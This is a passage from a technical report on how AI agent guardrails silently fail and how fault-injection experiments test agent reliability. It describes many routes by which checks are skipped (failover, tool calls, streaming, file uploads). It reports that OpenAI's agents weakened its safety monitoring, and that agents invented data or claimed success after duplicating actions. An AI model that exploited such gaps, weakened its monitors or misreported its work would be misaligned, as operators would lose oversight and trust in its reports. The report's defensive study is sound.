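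| Gray Swan, called through LiteLLM | Lets the text through | "guardrail_failed_to_respond" in the log | Messages the developer tells LiteLLM to skip |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Blocks with Cisco, lets the text through with CrowdStrike | Depends on the integration | Streamed text that reaches the user before the check, if the developer allows it |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | Lets the text through | None: the result is the same as for a clean message | Tool calls, for most of its checks |

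Defaults also change between versions. Until version 0.11.0, AISIX let unchecked requests through by default. It now blocks them unless a guardrail is explicitly set to fail open, so a company that upgrades may see outages where it previously had unchecked traffic. Upgrading can also loosen checks. The fail-open setting used to have no effect on AISIX's built-in checks for keywords and personal information, so if a developer had already turned it on, those checks will start letting unreadable requests through after an upgrade.

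A guardrail can have different defaults for different failures. When LiteLLM calls a guardrail from the company Fiddler, the request stops if Fiddler's server is unreachable. But if the server answers and one of its internal checks fails to finish, the default is to let the request through. A developer who tested the guardrail by disconnecting the network would see a block and wrongly conclude that it always fails closed.

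The safest course is to set the behavior explicitly for each tool, using the comparison described earlier, and to test each kind of failure separately. NVIDIA recommends testing timeouts, provider errors, malformed results and missing dependencies.

### Timeouts and crashes

The simplest cause of a missing verdict is a checking service that hangs. MuleSoft waits 5 seconds for Bedrock by default, while LiteLLM waits 30 seconds for Gray Swan. A guardrail that fails open still waits for the time limit to pass before it lets the agent continue. If such a guardrail has a 30-second limit and checks the input and output of all four model calls in the kettle refund, a hung service can add as much as four minutes (8 checks × 30 seconds), and this slowdown may be the first thing anyone notices.

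A service can also answer without giving a usable verdict. Gray Swan's service scores each message from 0 to 1, and LiteLLM treats anything else as a failed check, including an empty score, a score sent as text, or NaN ("not a number"). In most programming languages, testing whether NaN is at least 0.5 returns "false", so a simpler harness that blocks only scores of 0.5 or more would record a NaN score as clean.

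Errors can also look like ordinary text. When a model call fails inside NVIDIA's NeMo library, the library by default catches the error and returns the message "Internal server error." A harness that expects the model's answer could store that message or send it to a customer, much as Wu's assistant turned error messages into news.

### A missing dependency

*When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026) is a developer's account of a scanner that stopped scanning. The scanner was supposed to look for passwords and confidential names before Git, a program that tracks versions of code, recorded a change. It failed in four steps:

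1. Git ran a short script, which started a Python program to load the list of forbidden patterns.
2. The Python program needed an add-on package, but the copy of Python that ran didn't have it.
3. The program printed an error and produced no patterns.
4. The script treated the missing output as an empty list, found nothing to check and reported success, so Git recorded the change.

The error message appeared on the screen, but nobody saw it at the time. The computer had three copies of Python, and the one used in ordinary sessions had the package, so the scanner usually worked. The developer learned only from a later audit how long the protection had been weakened. It's unclear from the account how many changes went unscanned or whether any contained a password.

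A guardrail that relies on a language model can lose access to it in a similar way. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of why a check can't run. Unlike a timeout, that error won't clear by itself. The library fails open by default, so if a developer misspells the name, every message will skip that check from the first day.

Checking the settings at startup catches some of these mistakes. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, NeMo rejects a negative threshold or an address that doesn't begin with "http://" or "https://". A correctly written address for a server that no longer exists would still pass.

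### A route the guardrail never covered

Some traffic never reaches a working guardrail. AISIX checks chat messages but not files that an agent uploads or downloads, whatever the fail-open setting. The gateway scans a customer's complaint if the shop's agent puts it in a message, but not if the agent uploads it as a file. The log fields for guardrail results then stay empty, with no warning that the check was skipped.

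Tool calls are a more serious gap for agents. Bedrock's checking service has no category for them, so by default LiteLLM sends it only message text and tool results. In the kettle case, the guardrail checks the complaint and the order but not the model's request to refund $40. Version 1.112.0 added an option to send tool calls as text.

Whether a guardrail checks a request can also depend on how the agent makes it. One LiteLLM guardrail, PromptGuard, blocks requests if its service is unreachable, but by default it runs only when a request names it, according to LiteLLM. LiteLLM also documents a way to limit a guardrail to requests that don't use streaming. If the shop later turned on streaming to avoid timeouts, that guardrail would stop checking its agent's requests.

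In AISIX, a guardrail covers only the models, tool servers, users or teams it is attached to. Deleting a model also removes its guardrail attachments. A guardrail with no attachments left stays in the configuration but checks nothing, and the gateway logs a single warning. A guardrail attached to a model never inspects tool calls made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools.

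A company that builds an agent on a model provider's API shouldn't assume that it gets the safeguards in the provider's chatbot. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported on a nonprofit's test of seven chatbots, in which about a third of Claude's October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface, so missing safeguards may not explain the errors.

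### A rule that matches nothing

A guardrail can also return a verdict on every request and never block anything. The commit scanner had a second fault of this kind. After finding forbidden text, it removed any matches on a list of permitted exceptions. If the list contained an invalid pattern, the search tool failed and returned nothing. The script hid the error and, because the result was empty, treated every match as permitted.

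The search tool, grep, normally returns status 1 when no lines are left and 2 when an error occurs, but the script had treated both as success. The developer fixed this by making the scanner validate the list of exceptions before using it.

Bedrock can check whether an answer agrees with a reference text. According to LiteLLM's documentation, LiteLLM sends Bedrock only the answer by default, so the check has nothing to compare it against and "never blocks anything". A developer has to turn on a setting that also sends the user's question and the system prompt, which serves as the reference text.

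### Failover to a provider with different filters

Azure's content filter is part of Microsoft's service, so an agent that switches to another company's model loses it. The new provider's replies won't contain Azure's error object, so a harness that checks only for that object would detect no problem. Staying on Azure may not help, since Microsoft doesn't offer content filtering for certain model types in its serverless deployments.

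In AISIX, setting up failover can stop a guardrail from running. Suppose a shop attaches a guardrail to its main model, then puts that model and a backup into a group so that the gateway can switch between them. Once the agent sends its requests to the group, the guardrail no longer runs, even while the main model is working. To keep it running, the shop has to attach it to the group or to something broader, such as the whole environment.

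A guardrail that must keep working when an agent switches to a backup provider should run outside both providers' services and check both models' work. The agent should also be unable to change the guardrail's settings. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its own agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two cases.

### Matching actions with verdicts

The most direct way to find unchecked actions is to compare all the agent's actions with the guardrail's verdicts. Every hour, the shop could take the refunds in the payment company's records and look for a guardrail verdict with the same idempotency key. Any refund without a matching verdict went out unchecked. The list of refunds must come from the payment company or the refund tool, because a gateway has no record of requests that bypassed it.

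Comparing the number of refunds with the number of verdicts can miss refunds that have no verdict. If 12 of 300 refunds had no verdict, but 12 others had two each because the harness repeated the check, there would still be 300 verdicts.

The guardrail's log needs to distinguish a clean result, a block and a check that couldn't run. NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* defines only three decisions: allow, block and transform (rewrite the text). A check that couldn't run has to be assigned one of these, although the developer can attach an error code for a monitor to count. AISIX records the reason whenever a guardrail fails open, and labels blocks caused by an outage differently from blocks caused by forbidden content.

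An empty failure log doesn't prove that the guardrail checked everything. AISIX holds back a streamed reply while it checks the text, up to a size limit. A developer can choose to release replies that exceed the limit, and AISIX doesn't record those as bypasses. A log of completed checks would expose them, because they would have no verdict.

The monitor must also be able to identify a block. LiteLLM normally reports a Bedrock block as an HTTP 400 error, but it has an option to return status 200 with a refusal message in place of the model's reply. If the shop counts blocks by counting 400s, turning on that option would make its guardrail appear to have stopped working.

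### Requiring a verdict before the action

Matching finds an unchecked refund only after the shop has paid it. The refund tool can prevent the payment by rejecting any request that arrives without a verdict. The refund then waits, whether the check was missed because of a timeout, an uncovered route or a badly planned failover. This design fails closed, so it also causes the extra downtime calculated earlier.

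The verdict must apply to the exact action. It should specify the order and the amount, and the refund tool should compare both with the request. Otherwise, a verdict on a $40 refund could release a $400 one. If the model changes the amount after the check, the harness must get a new verdict.

A verdict should also include evidence that the check ran. The repaired commit scanner requires the Python program to finish without an error, its output to end with a completion marker, and the list of patterns to contain at least one entry. A refund guardrail could similarly record how many rules it loaded and which version of them it used. This would reveal an empty set of rules, but not a set whose rules are all wrong.

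With a strict requirement, each false alarm adds pressure to bypass the check. The scanner twice blocked its developer's legitimate changes to the scanner itself, because they contained the patterns it forbids. The developer added narrow, recorded exceptions instead of using Git's option to skip the check, and the scanner still looked for passwords in the excepted files. Similarly, a shop that lets its agent refund postage on top of the order price should still check that the money goes to the right customer.

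### How much a day without blocks shows

Many teams can see how often a guardrail blocks something, so a long silence might seem a good warning. If a guardrail normally blocks a share *b* of requests, independently, the chance that it blocks none of *n* requests is (1 − *b*)ⁿ. With *b* = 0.5%:

| Requests in a day | Expected blocks | Chance of no blocks from a working guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.995²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004 |
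| 200 | 1 | 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 |

A day without a block is strong evidence of a fault at 2,000 requests a day, but at 200 a working guardrail blocks nothing on more than one day in three. A team that wants only a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking a working guardrail for a faulty one has to wait for about 1,380 requests in a row without a block. That takes 17 hours at the higher volume and a week at the lower one.

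These figures are too optimistic if blocks come in clusters, for example when one frustrated customer rephrases a forbidden request several times. If blocks always come in groups of five, a day of 2,000 requests has two groups on average, and the chance of a day with no blocks rises from 0.00004 to about 0.14.

Counting blocks also works poorly when only part of the guardrail has failed. Suppose it stops checking half of the 2,000 requests, so the expected number of blocks falls from 10 to 5. A working guardrail would block five or fewer on about 7% of days, so one such day is weak evidence of a fault. Matching actions with verdicts would reveal the fault immediately, because 1,000 requests would have no verdict.

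The block rate can fall for harmless reasons too. NVIDIA recommends monitoring how a guardrail's decisions are distributed, but notes that a shift alone doesn't show whether the traffic, the model or the policy has changed.

### Sending positive controls

A team can check a guardrail without waiting for a real forbidden request by sending a positive control, a test item known to be bad, and confirming that the guardrail blocks it. Suppose the shop sends a $400 refund request for a $40 test order every hour. If a working guardrail always blocks that request, a single miss is enough to raise an alarm. The shop then finds a complete failure within an hour. By then, at most about 8 real requests have gone unchecked if the shop gets 200 a day, or about 83 if it gets 2,000.

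Intermittent faults take longer to find. If the guardrail skips a random 10% of requests, the shop needs 29 controls, or just over a day of them, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

The choice of control matters because many guardrails miss some bad items even when they are working. If a working guardrail catches a control 90% of the time, hourly tests would produce a false alarm about every 10 hours. Waiting for three misses in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every six weeks, and the shop would still find a complete failure within three hours. NVIDIA reports that one of NeMo's simple tests for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules) caught only 31% of those in its dataset. With controls picked at random from that dataset, it would take 19 misses in a row before the chance of a working test missing them all fell below 1 in 1,000. A team should instead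 pick items that the guardrail has caught reliably in the past.

Controls must take the same route as real requests, and each route needs its own control. A shop with three risky tools, two model providers, and both streamed and ordinary replies has 12 routes. Testing one route an hour covers each twice a day, so a fault on one could go undetected for up to 12 hours. The shop can test the most dangerous tool more often.

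Each control must be harmless if it gets through. The refund request should use a test order and a test payment account, or a broken guardrail could cost the shop $400 an hour. The monitor should also leave the controls out of its count of blocks, because 24 blocked controls a day could hide that the guardrail no longer blocks any real requests.

If the system fails closed, a crashed guardrail also blocks the control, so a block alone doesn't show that the guardrail works. The monitor therefore has to check the reason for the block, and AISIX makes this possible by labeling outages separately. The commit scanner's developer recommends pairing each forbidden item with a legitimate one that must pass, which would also expose a guardrail that blocks everything. LiteLLM has an option that skips text the guardrail has already passed in the same session, so the legitimate item may need a new session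 each time.

The scheduler that sends the controls can fail too. In an exercise published with the account, the developer sorts the latest health check into four states: healthy, failed, stale (too old to rely on) and missing. An alarm that sounds only on "failed" would not sound if the scheduler stopped, so the shop also needs an alarm for when no recent result arrives.

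## Experiments that inject faults into agents

Fault injection tests a whole agent the way a positive control tests one guardrail. Researchers cause a failure on purpose and record how the agent responds.

### How a fault injector works

An injector is a layer of software between the agent and whatever it calls, so the agent's own code stays the same. When the kettle agent looks up the order, the request passes through the injector, which can forward it untouched, return an error without contacting the database, hold the reply for 30 seconds, or change the price in the reply from $40 to $48. The injector then logs what it did.

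A schedule determines which calls fail. A transient fault affects one call, an intermittent fault comes and goes, and a permanent fault affects every call until someone repairs it. The injector picks faults with a random-number generator that starts from a recorded number, called a seed, so another team can repeat the schedule. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with computer networks, uses the same seed for every interface it compares. Two runs with the same seed can still differ because the model's output varies, so researchers repeat each task. They may also run the injector with its faults turned off to check that the injector itself doesn't change the results.

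Most fault injectors sit between the agent and its tools. Others alter the model's replies or the messages between agents. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a method that flips two bits in one of the model's billions of weights and leaves them flipped for the whole run. The harness and tools work normally, so this imitates a hardware fault at the provider that raises no error.

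Developers can run simpler tests themselves. *Chaos Testing*, from the documentation of the Strands Agents framework, covers tool timeouts, network errors and corrupted replies, as well as refusals and empty or malformed output from the model.

### A fault mix taken from bug reports

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based their mix of faults on bug reports, whereas researchers usually invent the faults they inject. They collected discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that offer tools to agents through MCP, and used a language model to classify 57,240 of the threads. About a quarter described a failure. Of the failures the team could use, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed replies with no error, and 10% were delays or hangs. About 91% were permanent.

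Their tool, MCP-Injector, reproduces this mix. The team gave 25 tasks to two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B, in three harnesses: a planning loop from the benchmark MCP-Bench, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain. Each combination ran three times without the injector, three times with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and three times with it adding faults, for 1,350 runs in all. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers.

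The faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Completion rates fell less, from 95–100% to 88–97%, depending on the model and harness. On tasks that agents finished both with and without faults, the score still fell by 57%, so most of the loss came from poor answers rather than unfinished runs.

| Outcome | What the agent did | Share of the 450 runs with faults |
|---|---|---|
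| Partial degradation | Gave an answer of much lower quality | 56% |
| Unaffected | Did about as well as usual | 7% to 19%, depending on model and harness |
| Not finished | Ran out of time or turns, or crashed | 7% |
| Tool bypass | Gave a plausible answer without tool evidence | 6% |
| Graceful degradation | Admitted that a tool was unavailable, or offered what help it could | Part of the remainder |
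| Catastrophic completion | Finished, but with nothing useful in the answer | Part of the remainder |

In one case of tool bypass, an agent converted units from memory. The judge gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. The agent had made no tool call, so no fault had reached it, and the same was true of 17 of the 27 bypass cases. Agents also bypassed their tools in 21 of the 450 runs without injected faults, so faults were not the main cause. Answering from memory may be harmless for unit conversions, but a shop's agent that didn't look up a customer's order would have to make up the details.

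The judge could also give sensible behavior a low score. One agent scored zero on every measure after telling the user that it couldn't reach a map search tool and offering to try another approach. The average of 3.23 therefore combines bad answers with some honest admissions of failure that an operator might prefer.

Much of the drop also came from how long the faults lasted. The injector chose a fault at the first tool call, and a permanent fault then affected every later call to every tool. The injector had a 66% chance of choosing a permanent error, after which no tool worked again. No agent could then do a task that needed live data. The 60% drop mainly measures how much the tasks depended on tools, and only partly how well the agents coped.

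People also tend to report bugs they can reproduce, which favors permanent faults, so Iannillo and colleagues describe their mix of faults as a stress test. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults the injector delivered were transient or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about short outages.

### Model size and harness

Under faults, the larger model kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.39 to 0.37, where 1 is the whole fault-free score, so either model could still have a large advantage. The larger model finished fewer of its runs under faults, 91.1% compared with 95.6%, but about half of that gap was already there without faults. The results show no benefit from size in these two models, but they don't rule one out.

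Scores fell least in LangChain. They fell 0.93 points more in the planning loop, a barely significant difference, and 0.84 points more in the Agents SDK, which was not a significant difference. The harnesses also made different numbers of tool calls, so the planning loop encountered 8.6 faults per run and LangChain encountered 2.3.

After a faulty call, agents tried a different tool 57% of the time, repeated the same tool 21% of the time, and otherwise stopped and wrote an answer. Switching tools is often sensible, but it couldn't work here because a permanent fault affected every tool. The experiment's design may therefore be unfair to the planning loop, which switched after 68% of its faults.

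The team also read the reasoning that the larger model wrote in the planning loop. In the examples, the model never distinguished a permanent error from a temporary one. It tended to guess that it had formatted the request wrongly, then repeated the request with a small change or tried a similar tool. One run called the same failing tool 12 times in a row. A harness can prevent this with a circuit breaker for each tool, regardless of which calls the model requests.

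### Faults in the model's own replies

The experiments so far broke the tools and left the model working. AgentChaos, built by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), changes the replies from the model itself, which makes it the closest of these tests to a provider failure. It intercepts them at the HTTP layer and can inject six kinds of fault:

- **Errors and timeouts**, as from an overloaded server.
- **Empty or truncated replies**, with truncation keeping only the first 30% of the text.
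- **Garbled characters**, or **a reply in the wrong format**, such as a web page in place of JSON.

Each fault can hit one call, the first three calls, every call, or each call with a 30% chance. At 30%, about three-quarters of kettle refunds, which take four model calls each, would have at least one altered reply. The tool has 65 configurations, including combined faults and timing tests.

AgentChaos tested five agent systems with four models and measured how much the faults reduced the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. The figures below, from the project page, are for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They give the reduction in percentage points, averaged over fault configurations.

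| Agent system | GPT-5.2 | Seed-1.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (a fixed sequence of stages) | 49.3 | 46.8 | 48.6 | 46.5 |
| MAD (agents that debate) | 18.3 | 19.1 | 24.2 | 17.7 |
| AutoGen (a coder and an executor) | 21.4 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 15.4 |
| EvoMAC (agents that revise their work) | 23.5 | 20.6 | 18.5 | 19.9 |

MapCoder did far worse than the others with every model. Each stage passes its output forward to the next, so a damaged plan probably has little chance of being corrected before it reaches the coding stage. A single early fault could cut such a pipeline's success by up to 84%, depending on the setup.

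In the project page's figures, the ranking of the systems varies by model, although the page also states that it is identical for all four. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with each of the other three. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a rigid pipeline is fragile whichever model it uses.

The fifth system, a coding agent called Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 points, but on a different and harder set of tasks. An agent that solves few tasks without faults can't lose many points, so this figure alone doesn't show that Mini-SE is robust.

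Truncated replies did the most damage, more than HTTP 500 errors, which look more serious. This is probably because agent systems usually retry after an obvious error, but a truncated reply looks complete, so the next step uses it. Automatic diagnosis afterward correctly identified truncation only 4.3% of the time.

One AgentChaos fault only truncates the reply, while another also sets the stop reason to show that the reply reached its length limit. Plain truncation presumably leaves the stop reason unchanged, so a harness that checks it would detect only the second fault. Real replies that reach the length limit normally have the matching stop reason, so plain truncation is a harder test than many real cases.

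The "error" fault may also differ from a real outage. In the documentation's sample record, the agent receives "HTTP 500: Internal Server Error" as the text of a reply. If the harness gets that text inside an otherwise normal response, its code for handling a real status 500 never runs. The test then resembles the false "platform crisis" in Wu's assistant, where error text ended up in a field meant for data.

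According to the project's code page, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, the team rebuilt all five systems on Google's agent framework, so the tests didn't cover any retry logic in the original software. The team also excluded tasks in which the fault never occurred. The figures therefore show the damage once a fault has happened, and an operator would have to multiply them by a real fault rate to estimate losses.

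### Timeouts and rate limits

Two other studies found that agents cope well with timeouts and similar errors. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) gave agents simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and made about 17.5% of tool calls fail. A fixed program, not a language model, graded the runs by checking the final state of the simulated database. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial replies, 77 with a mixture of faults, and 75 with rate limits.

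Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, and reports that some agents abandoned the task after hitting a rate limit instead of retrying. But the gap between timeouts and rate limits is only four runs, with 80 runs of each, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

The other result was that a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that also critiqued its own mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. The self-critique didn't help here, although these samples are also small.

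*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks, some of which involved refunds. It injected API, authentication and tool-calling faults with a probability of 20%. Each model's score is its accuracy with faults divided by its accuracy without them, so an agent that normally solves 80% of tasks and solves 76% under faults scores 0.95. Most models scored near the maximum of 1. Many handled reworded instructions less well than technical faults.

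The persistence of the faults can explain most of the difference between these results and the 60% drop in the MCP-Injector study. If each attempt fails independently 20% of the time, three attempts all fail in fewer than 1% of cases, so an agent that retries will nearly always succeed, but retrying never works if the fault is permanent. Real provider outages lie between these extremes. The median incident on OpenAI's API took over an hour to resolve, which makes it effectively permanent for a three-minute job.

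Delays can also spread through a system. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) paused one model call for one second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. They ran each of 30 tasks five times. The pause lengthened runs by a mean of 48 seconds and a median of 14. In a simple two-agent demonstration, the same pause added only about one second.

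Seyedghorban and colleagues attribute the larger effect to a delay that cascades through later steps. But a one-second pause doesn't change the text the next agent receives. ChatDev's runs also vary in length by chance, and a few unusually long ones could raise the average well above the median. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs would show how much of the 48 seconds is noise.

### Faults that return no error

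Agents do much worse when a tool returns bad data without an error than when the tool fails to run properly. *AgentCheck* (2026) injected twelve types of fault into five agent configurations. The agents passed 184 of 200 tests on the four types in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 95 of 200 on the four in which the tool ran but returned poor data. The other four types were security faults.

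The choice of model affected results on the data faults, where the DeepSeek agent passed 29 of 40 tests and the Llama agent passed 13. Four of the five configurations passed at least 39 of 40 tests on tool failures, so a team that tested only for tool failures would see almost no difference between those four.

In the MCP-Injector runs, the injector altered an average of 7.5 calls per run when a permanent fault corrupted the data and reported success, compared with 4.2 when the fault returned an error. The agents given corrupted data kept calling the broken tool and collecting more false information.

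*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) found such failures in real commercial services without injecting any faults. In one service that searches for people by job, a request for the level "vp" returned 28,417 results, but one for "vice_president" returned none. Both replies had status 200 and no error message. The service also ignored a badly written limit on company size and returned the same 160,884 results as a search with no limit.

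The team sent 219 deliberately altered requests to services from 27 vendors. When a service's machine-readable description listed the permitted values or format, all 111 invalid requests produced an error. When the rule appeared only in a sentence for human readers, 44 of 61 invalid requests failed silently.

Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary questions that would lead them into these traps. In 94 runs, the agent ended up with an empty result that was wrong. The outcomes were:

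- In 11 runs (12%), the agent tried a different value, and none of those attempts recovered any data.
- In 41%, the agent told the user that no such records existed, and in 28% it did so without any hedging.
- In 12%, the agent invented a figure. One model estimated from memory that US companies employ 5 to 7 million engineers.

For a shop, the equivalent would be an agent that searches for orders marked "damaged" in a database that uses the word "defective". The search finds nothing, and the agent tells a customer that their order doesn't exist.

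The 12% counts only agents that tried another value, so it is a narrow measure of noticing. Most answers included some hedging, so more agents may have acknowledged doubt in their text. The researchers chose questions they knew would cause trouble, so the 41% doesn't estimate the rate in everyday work. On two other vendors' services, 355 tool calls produced no false empty results. But on one of these services, models asked for certified pre-owned cars searched for "used" cars in all 23 attempts, and the results looked normal.

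A language model classified the final answers, and the researchers disclose a commercial interest, since they are affiliated with Monid, whose gateway carried all the requests. But others can easily check their main practical finding. For the worst parameter, the models chose an invalid value in all 88 attempts. After the team added the permitted values to the machine-readable description, the models made no invalid choices in 89 attempts.

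Agents that work in teams can also damage each other's messages. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) classifies these communication faults and injects them into multi-agent systems, on the grounds that many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. A lost message may produce no error, because the receiving agent doesn't know it was sent. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool can drop, delay or shorten such messages, but their published tests cover only delays.

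### Overriding a guardrail during a task

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a guardrail failure. They injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications, including one that writes database queries and one that helps with recruitment. In 25 runs, they replaced the guardrail's verdict with a pass.

The experiment tested whether five language models could find the fault from the record of each run, not how the agents behaved. The models listed the three most likely faults. They identified a failed tool call in at least 23 of 25 cases, but the overridden guardrail in at most one of 25. In the guardrail cases, they usually answered that nothing was wrong. Showing them a normal run of the same task for comparison didn't help.

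Part of this result may come from the experiment's design. Zhang and colleagues describe the overridden requests as ones that the guardrail should block, but they also explain that the guardrail passed harmless inputs in the normal run too. In those cases, the override changed nothing visible in the record, so no detector could have found it.

A false pass is also harder to find than a missing verdict, because matching actions with verdicts doesn't expose it. An operator would need a positive control to discover it.

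None of these experiments measures what an agent does after its guardrail stops working. If the guardrail only blocks actions, the agent may behave as before, and the harm depends on how often it proposes harmful actions. If the guardrail also sends corrections, the agent loses that advice, and its work could get worse. An experiment could separate these effects by turning the guardrail off halfway through half the runs and comparing the agent's later actions with those in the other runs.

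### What the designs leave out

The main experiments differ in ways that limit how far their results apply to a provider outage.

| Experiment | What it disturbs | Models | How often faults occur | Who grades the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iannillo and colleagues | Tool replies | gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B | In 88% of runs, mostly on every call | A language model |
| AgentChaos | Model replies | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Seed-1.8 | Set by hand, from one call to all | Benchmark success rates |
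| Gupta | Tool replies | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | Set by hand, 17.5% of calls | A program that checks the database |
| Rabanser and colleagues | API, authentication and tool calls | 15 models, up to mid-2026 | Set by hand, 20% | Benchmark accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | Nothing: real services misread the request | 12 models | Tasks chosen to cause the failure | A language model |

The most important gap is that tool faults leave the model running, so it can still make a new plan after an error. During a provider outage, only the harness can respond. An agent could pass every tool-fault test and still stop between the refund and the email because nobody wrote code to handle an outage at that point.

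These tests also make retrying look safer than it is. In Gupta's design, the injector returns a timeout without running the tool, so a second attempt can never duplicate the first. MCP-Injector likewise holds or drops the request in its simulated hangs. Neither tests a refund that succeeds but whose reply gets lost. An agent that repeats every timed-out refund without checking whether it went through could therefore do well in both experiments and still pay some customers twice. An injector could test this by forwarding the request, discarding the reply and counting the refunds afterward.

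The experimenters chose the fault rates rather than measuring them on live services. *ANI-Gamut* deliberately sets its rate above realistic levels, which helps to expose differences between designs but can't predict how often an agent will fail in real use. Even MCP-Injector's mix of faults reflects only which kinds people report, not how often tool calls fail.

Many of the models tested in these experiments are small or old. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), for example, takes 23 faults from a study of 150 production incidents and runs each one 100 times, using GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Newer models may notice bad data more often, but they can't do anything about an outage of the service that runs them, so the results for harnesses may stay accurate for longer than the results for models.

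Grading is another weakness of these experiments. A judge that gives zero to an honest "I can't reach the order system" and 9.8 to an answer from memory rewards the wrong behavior for an agent that handles money. Gupta's check of the final database is better, but it gives no separate credit for a safe stop. A shop testing its own agent could count four things: refunds paid once, refunds paid twice, customers left without an email, and cases handed to a person with a correct summary. It could cut off the model after each step of the kettle refund in turn, for ten seconds, ten minutes and a day, and compare the counts.

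## Experiments on what helps agents recover

Fault-injection studies show how agents fail, and newer experiments test remedies. Remedies for repeated actions are the most urgent, because a shop loses money as soon as it issues a refund twice.

### Refunds that go out twice

A harness that loses the reply to a refund request can't determine whether the payment went out. If it sends the request again, the customer may get $80 back for a $40 kettle.

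Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, separates preventing a second payment from finding out what happened to the first. Xu built a harness that recorded each action on disk before sending it and attached an idempotency key that the receiving system checked. After a failure, the harness queried that system to find out whether the action had taken effect, a step Xu calls reconciliation.

In 200 trials with crashes or repeated deliveries, the full harness never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so 117 times. When Xu turned off reconciliation but kept the keys, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the harness crashed just after an action took effect, it couldn't tell whether the action had happened. In a later test on Linux with lost or delayed replies, the full harness completed all 100 actions and the version without reconciliation completed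 none. For the kettle, a key alone would prevent the second $40 but could leave the customer without an email.

This result depends partly on the design of Xu's harness, which marked an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of sending it again. If the payment company returns the stored result for a repeated key, as Stripe does, resending the request would also reveal the outcome. Reconciliation matters most when the key has expired or the service doesn't store results.

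The duplicate rates also depend on which actions Xu tested. When replies were lost or delayed, the simpler versions repeated all 66 alerts and ticket updates but none of the 34 changes to a case's status, because the receiving system accepted a change only if the case was still in its earlier state. A payment company that refused to refund an order twice would give similar protection. Xu replayed 96 recorded model replies in the trials rather than using a live model.

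The safeguards slowed the full harness to about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version, though blocking unauthorized actions didn't contribute to the slowdown. The full harness also did not mark an action as finished without a saved record, so 75 of 100 faults in saving records left actions unresolved.

### When live models decide whether to retry

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested live models on the same problem in simulated billing, email and other services. The study covers nine models and 25,930 runs. The table shows how often the six strongest models duplicated an action.

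| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out but reported a server error | HTTP 500 | 8% |
| The service was still working on it and finished 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

Strong models handled lost replies well because they checked the service's records before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of the runs with lost replies. But checking the records doesn't help while the first request is still in progress. For example, an agent that finds no record of a refund sends a second request, and then both refunds go through.

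Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem unless the harness knows the longest time a request can stay in progress. Until that time passes, a request that never arrived looks exactly like one still on its way. When the delay was always 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 minutes. When the harness attached idempotency keys, 94% were right and the average run took a minute and a half.

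Most of the simulated services didn't accept keys at first. When Li changed them all to accept keys, agents attached keys in 98% of runs with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried in-progress requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to it.

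Automatic retries by software beneath the agent cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate action, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a shop can't rely on the agent's report to find double refunds.

The choice of key shouldn't depend on the model either. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed models a valid key and an invalid one after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". The related models Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The tests ran with the models' reasoning turned off, so Luna might do better in normal use, but the model doesn't have to choose if the harness stores the key and attaches it.

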